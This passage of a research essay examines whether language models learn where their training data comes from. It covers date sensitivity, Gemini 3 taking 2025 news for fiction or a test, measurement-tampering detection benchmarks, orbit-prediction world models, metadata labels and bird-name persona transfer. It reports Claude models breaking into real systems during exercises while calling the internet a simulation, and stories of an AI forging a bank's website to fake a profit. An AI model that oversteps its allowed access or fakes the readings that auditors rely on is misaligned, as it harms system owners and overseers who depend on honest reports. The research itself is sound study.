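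Surprisingly, talkie matches a given year less well than GPT-6 Astra and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, even though it has seen hardly any modern text. It does better than Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on a century of text doesn't teach a model to separate the decades within it. More books survive from the end of the period than from the beginning, so a model that can't reliably separate the decades will tend to sound late. The model learned something closer to the archive as a whole than to the perspective of any one year.

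However, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is not evidence of how well it would do on dates after its training cutoff. Every year in the test lies well inside the period its training data covers, and that data includes both writing from 1884 and a great deal of later commentary on it. The data contains no such writing about dates after the cutoff.

A date that is irrelevant to the task can still change a model's output. Many chat systems insert the current date into the hidden instructions that precede the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) varied only this date while running six open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on four standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, programming and following instructions. They set the models to pick the most probable token each time, so a rerun with the same date gave exactly the same output.

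Changing the date from one to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size did. Total scores barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out.

They also searched for the most disruptive dates in any year. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. Llama's hidden instructions also give December 2023 as the end of its knowledge, and with such dates it often questioned the date and refused to answer. The losses depended on particular strings of characters rather than on the model recognizing that a date fell outside its training period. When they fixed the day at 14 July and varied only the year, from 1 to 9999, no year lowered the score by more than 5.2 points. The other four models, none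 of them from the Llama family, showed no comparable losses from refusal.

The study shows how much noise affects any test of whether models can act as if it were a certain year, though none of its tasks tests this directly. If changing the date by one day changes 4% of the answers to arithmetic and programming questions, a model that rejects an article dated 2050 but accepts the same article dated 2100 may not be reasoning about either year. A reliable version of the 2023 trial would need many dates, many articles and several wordings of the question.

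### Real news taken for fiction

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ran only through 2024, made the mistake that Hubinger's group had looked for, this time with real articles. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November and could not convince it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only once it had access to live information.

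The problem also came up in ordinary work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by someone who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the writer asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue. Although the model's instructions gave the correct date, the summary of its reasoning called the newsletter a "purely fictional scenario", partly because it mentioned GPT-5, which the model treated as invented. At other times, the model treated the situation as a test.

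If a model has learned a camera with a strict end date, it should treat text set in late 2025 as fiction, because nearly every such passage written up to 2024 is a plan, a forecast or a story. Concluding that someone is running a test is closer to the other failure, in which a general inductor mistakes its observations for a prompt. Gemini 3 responded in both ways, so the episode does not favour one account of the camera over the other.

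*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more serious case. Claude models broke into real systems during exercises whose instructions said the models had no internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the rest of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

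Such cases are weak evidence of anthropic capture, or anything close to it, in pure predictors. The instructions in the Claude exercises were false, and a predictor that believed them would have had good reason to expect a simulation. Developers also train these agents to complete tasks, often in artificial environments, so "this is a test" has usually been correct in their experience. An agent's written reasoning may also serve to justify what it is about to do to complete its task, and a model that only predicts text has no such task.

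Comparing an agent with the same model before fine-tuning would help separate these causes. If the earlier model also continued a genuine 2025 article as fiction, the habit would have come from pre-training. Otherwise, fine-tuning would be the more likely source, even if it had nothing to do with dates. Training on a list of old bird names can be enough to make a model write as if it were in the 19th century.

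## Tests where the origin of the data is known, 2023 to 2026

Nobody outside a company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can list every process that put text into a commercial model's training data, so it is hard to check what the model has learned about those processes. Several research groups have avoided this problem by choosing the source of the data themselves. They simulate a vault or a solar system, or label each document with its origin, and compare what a model learned with what they know to be true.

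### Readings that can be faked

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a working version of the imaginary diamond vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They wrote thousands of short Python programs, each of which creates a vault with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code, and three print statements output how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the vault's description of its contents includes the word "Diamond".

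In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector's code has overwritten the other two checks so that they always return the value for a diamond. All three readings are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the diamond is still there.

The training data consists of 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs use only simple actions that cannot produce a fake positive, so a positive reading guarantees a diamond. The untrusted programs also use more complicated actions, and 10% of them are fake positives. A language model trains on the readings from both sets until it can predict them from the code. The researchers then try to turn the model into a detector that distinguishes real positives from fake ones, without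 using the true answers for any untrusted program.

Three other datasets have the same structure. The scores below, for predicting the readings, are the chance that the model rates a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Example of a fake positive | One reading | All readings positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Overwritten checks report a diamond that is gone | 0.97 | 0.93 |
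| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI forges the bank's website | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Rewritten texts | A different instruction adds the features that the readings look for | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Program correctness | A function that doubles its first number passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

One detection method uses failed attempts at tampering. A robber who fakes two readings may miss the third, so a mix of positive and negative readings suggests that somebody interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these mixed cases from the model's activations, then used it on programs whose readings were all positive. Another method removes the direction in the activations that separates positive readings from negative ones, then trains a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that the remaining information is about the diamond.

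On the stories, the probe for mixed readings did best, but it did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. The model's activations therefore contained the information needed to tell a real profit from a faked one, although the model was trained only to predict what an auditor would find. Probes trained on the trusted stories alone did worse than guessing and tended to rate faked profits higher than real ones. The answers are true only in a limited sense, since GPT-4 wrote the stories and decided how each one really turned out.

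The mixed-readings probe also beat the simple methods on the rewritten texts, but no method clearly beat them on program correctness. For the diamonds, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. All four fall well short of it in the results section but are close to it in the summary table.

These results support the expectation that a good predictor represents both the world and the camera, at least where predicting the readings requires both. They are less encouraging about extracting that information from the predictor. The researchers also wrote the tampering by hand, and no AI system was trying to evade the detectors.

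### Good orbits and bad forces

A model may also predict very accurately without learning the quantities a scientist would use to explain the data. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

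The simulation computes every orbit from the force between a planet and its star:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The data contain positions but no masses or forces, so these are hidden states. To test whether the network had learned them, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces, using the correct forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. Its predicted force vectors at the remaining points were poor. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same labels, so the labels were sufficient.

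The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in a much larger set of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

In an experiment with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues took a model that predicted moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the whole board. The model often placed pieces wrongly, but its mistaken board allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. This suggests that a model that only has to predict the next move may not distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

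*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result of Vafa and colleagues to how they recorded the orbits. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were adjacent. The paper found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together, and that it represented a circular orbit internally as a blurred cloud. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute a force that depends on distance.

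Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions each network received and measured how well simple probes could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's activations.

| Past positions the network can see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
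| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions it computed the force, as Newton would. The ellipse method made smaller errors over long stretches, even though it is the shallower explanation of the motion. The Newtonian result also depends on every star in these simulations having the same mass. Stars in the original study ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass, and two positions of a planet are not enough to work out its star's mass.

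*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) challenges the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues more directly. It argues that the network had learned about distance and speed but lost this knowledge during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data from our solar system, the star always has the same mass, so a network can fit the forces with shortcuts that fail elsewhere. After fine-tuning, neurons that had tracked distance no longer did.

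The strongest reply to the poor force arrows is that the test damaged what it was supposed to measure. This explains the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass in the fine-tuning data for those formulas.

Changes to the original training also help, but only partly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares ordinary next-token training with a version that uses relative coordinates and an additional form of learning about change over time. The new version raised the score for force direction from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 means that every force arrow points the right way and 0 is no better than chance. A constant error of about 57 degrees would give a score of 0.544. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.271 for ordinary training and 0.413 for the new version.

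Kepler's ellipses describe how planets move, so a network that learns them has still learned something about the physical world. The bins come from the camera and correspond to nothing in space, but they affected how much the network learned about the planets. In both cases, the network's accuracy on new orbits did not show that the forces would be wrong.

### Telling the model where a text came from

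With text, researchers can state the source directly. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a simple formula to show what a model must do without such a label:

p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) × p(f | context)

Here f is the source of the text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. The formula is like the earlier sum over worlds and cameras, except that only the source varies. The second factor, p(f | context), is an inference about the camera.

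Suppose the training data come equally from Wikipedia and Reddit, and a chatty sentence is three times as common on Reddit. After four such sentences, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of Reddit, and the model gives Wikipedia a weight of about 1%. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change which source the model infers. If developers supply the source f as an input, the sum reduces to p(next | context, f) and the model doesn't have to infer f.

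The formula sums over only a short list of sources, so it doesn't establish whether a real network also gives weight to other sources when a text fits none of the listed ones well.

Users can fake ordinary labels. Castillo and colleagues addressed this problem in their model Mancelle-3B by putting the information in a separate channel that influences the text but cannot be changed by it. The channel carries descriptions of the coming passage, chosen from a list of 844 features, instead of the name of a source. The model kept following these descriptions under hostile prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable open models. This protects only against people who control the text, because someone with access to the channel can still enter a false description.

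Labels can also make training more efficient. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, placing different labels before each page. The table gives average scores on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Label before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
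| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3 |
| Rough quality score | 46.6 |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3 |
| Rough topic and format | 46.7 |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

The differences are small, but a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full URLs matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Detailed quality scores reduced the number of tokens needed by about as much. An earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found the same reduction with URLs but none with rough quality or topic labels.

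Better scores do not prove that a model has learned what a website is. The part of a web address after the site name often repeats the page's title, so the model can copy words from it. This made the training text easier to predict, but that part of the address alone did little to improve test scores. Meaningless tokens also gave some of the benefit. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the page's quality, so it had begun to sort pages without being told anything about them.

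*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) concludes from its experiments that labels help by grouping documents by source or topic. One experiment replaced each address with a random string, which still shows that two pages belong together but contains no readable information about the site. A model could benefit in this way while treating "en.wikipedia.org" only as a label for a group of documents.

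There is some evidence that labels change how a model represents a text's author. Fan and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 13 journalists had written an article in the *Guardian*. The probes did best on models trained with addresses or detailed topic labels and worst on the model trained without labels. An author's style is part of the process that turns events into text, so this result is closer to evidence of learning the data-collection process than a higher test score is.

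At least one large model, the 196-billion-parameter Step 3.5 Flash, was trained with a readable label before each example giving the example's type, language, subject area and source. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model was trained to predict both the label and the text for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens. After that, the label stayed in the input, but the model was trained to predict only the text.

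In the first phase, the model learns explicitly how often each kind of source appears in the data, which ordinary pre-training leaves implicit. The label comes before any of the text, so the model can best predict it from these frequencies. They reflect how StepFun, the developer, assembled its collection, and have little to do with how common such writing is in the world.

### Old bird names and the 19th century

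A model can also pick up the origin of its data when that origin isn't labelled. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). They used 208 names that are no longer current, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then took on a 19th-century manner in answers unrelated to birds. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's group found a much weaker effect in open-weight models.

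Clarke and colleagues strengthened this effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. They fine-tuned each on 600 requests from a user called Michael, all answered with obsolete names. When Michael then asked general questions, Qwen answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. They then added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The rate for Michael's questions rose to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma, while the rate for other users stayed low.

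The added examples contain nothing old-fashioned, but they provide a contrast. When every example has an old name, the model can treat old names as a feature of questions about birds. When James and Alice get current names for the same requests, the difference must be due to Michael. Current names for exactly the same species worked best, while general instructions used instead of bird names had no effect.

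Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is how much of the trait the model shows, n_p is the number of examples carrying the trait, and n_c is the number of contrasting examples. q measures how closely the two kinds of request match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull of the model's original behaviour for the task and the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 trait examples, L rises from about 0.03 with no contrasting examples to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched ones.

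The researchers compared the formula with the results of another experiment. They told a copy of Qwen to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. Although none of the lists contained a German word, the second copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time.

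The trained model picked up a trait of the system that wrote its data, but it may not have done so by inferring anything about the source. Earlier work found that such hidden transfer requires the two models to start from the same weights. If the numbers contained ordinary evidence of a German speaker, a different model should be able to use it too. Shared starting weights can't explain the result with the bird names, because those come from a printed book. The model probably used what it already knew about old names.

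It is less clear what the model learned from them. It might have learned to treat the year as about 1838, to treat the text as coming from Audubon's book, or to play a person from that time. If it had learned to link the text to the book, current names from the same book might also have some effect. Models trained only on those names gave 19th-century answers at most 4.9% of the time. This result doesn't rule out the book, because current names also appear in modern field guides and so are weak evidence for Audubon.

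The dependence on Michael's name fits a persona better than a belief about the date, since the year should not depend on whether the name is Michael, James or Alice. But the researchers built that dependence into the training data. They also had another language model judge whether each answer showed a 19th-century persona, and found this judge lenient. Questions about the 1860s would help separate the explanations, because a model imitating a book from 1838 should not produce facts from that decade, while one imitating the century in general might.

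None of these experiments directly tests whether a model has learned a fixed physical camera or is a general inductor. Such a test would need data from a kind of source the model had not trained on, but in all four lines of work the researchers either used familiar kinds of source or fine-tuned the model on the new kind first.
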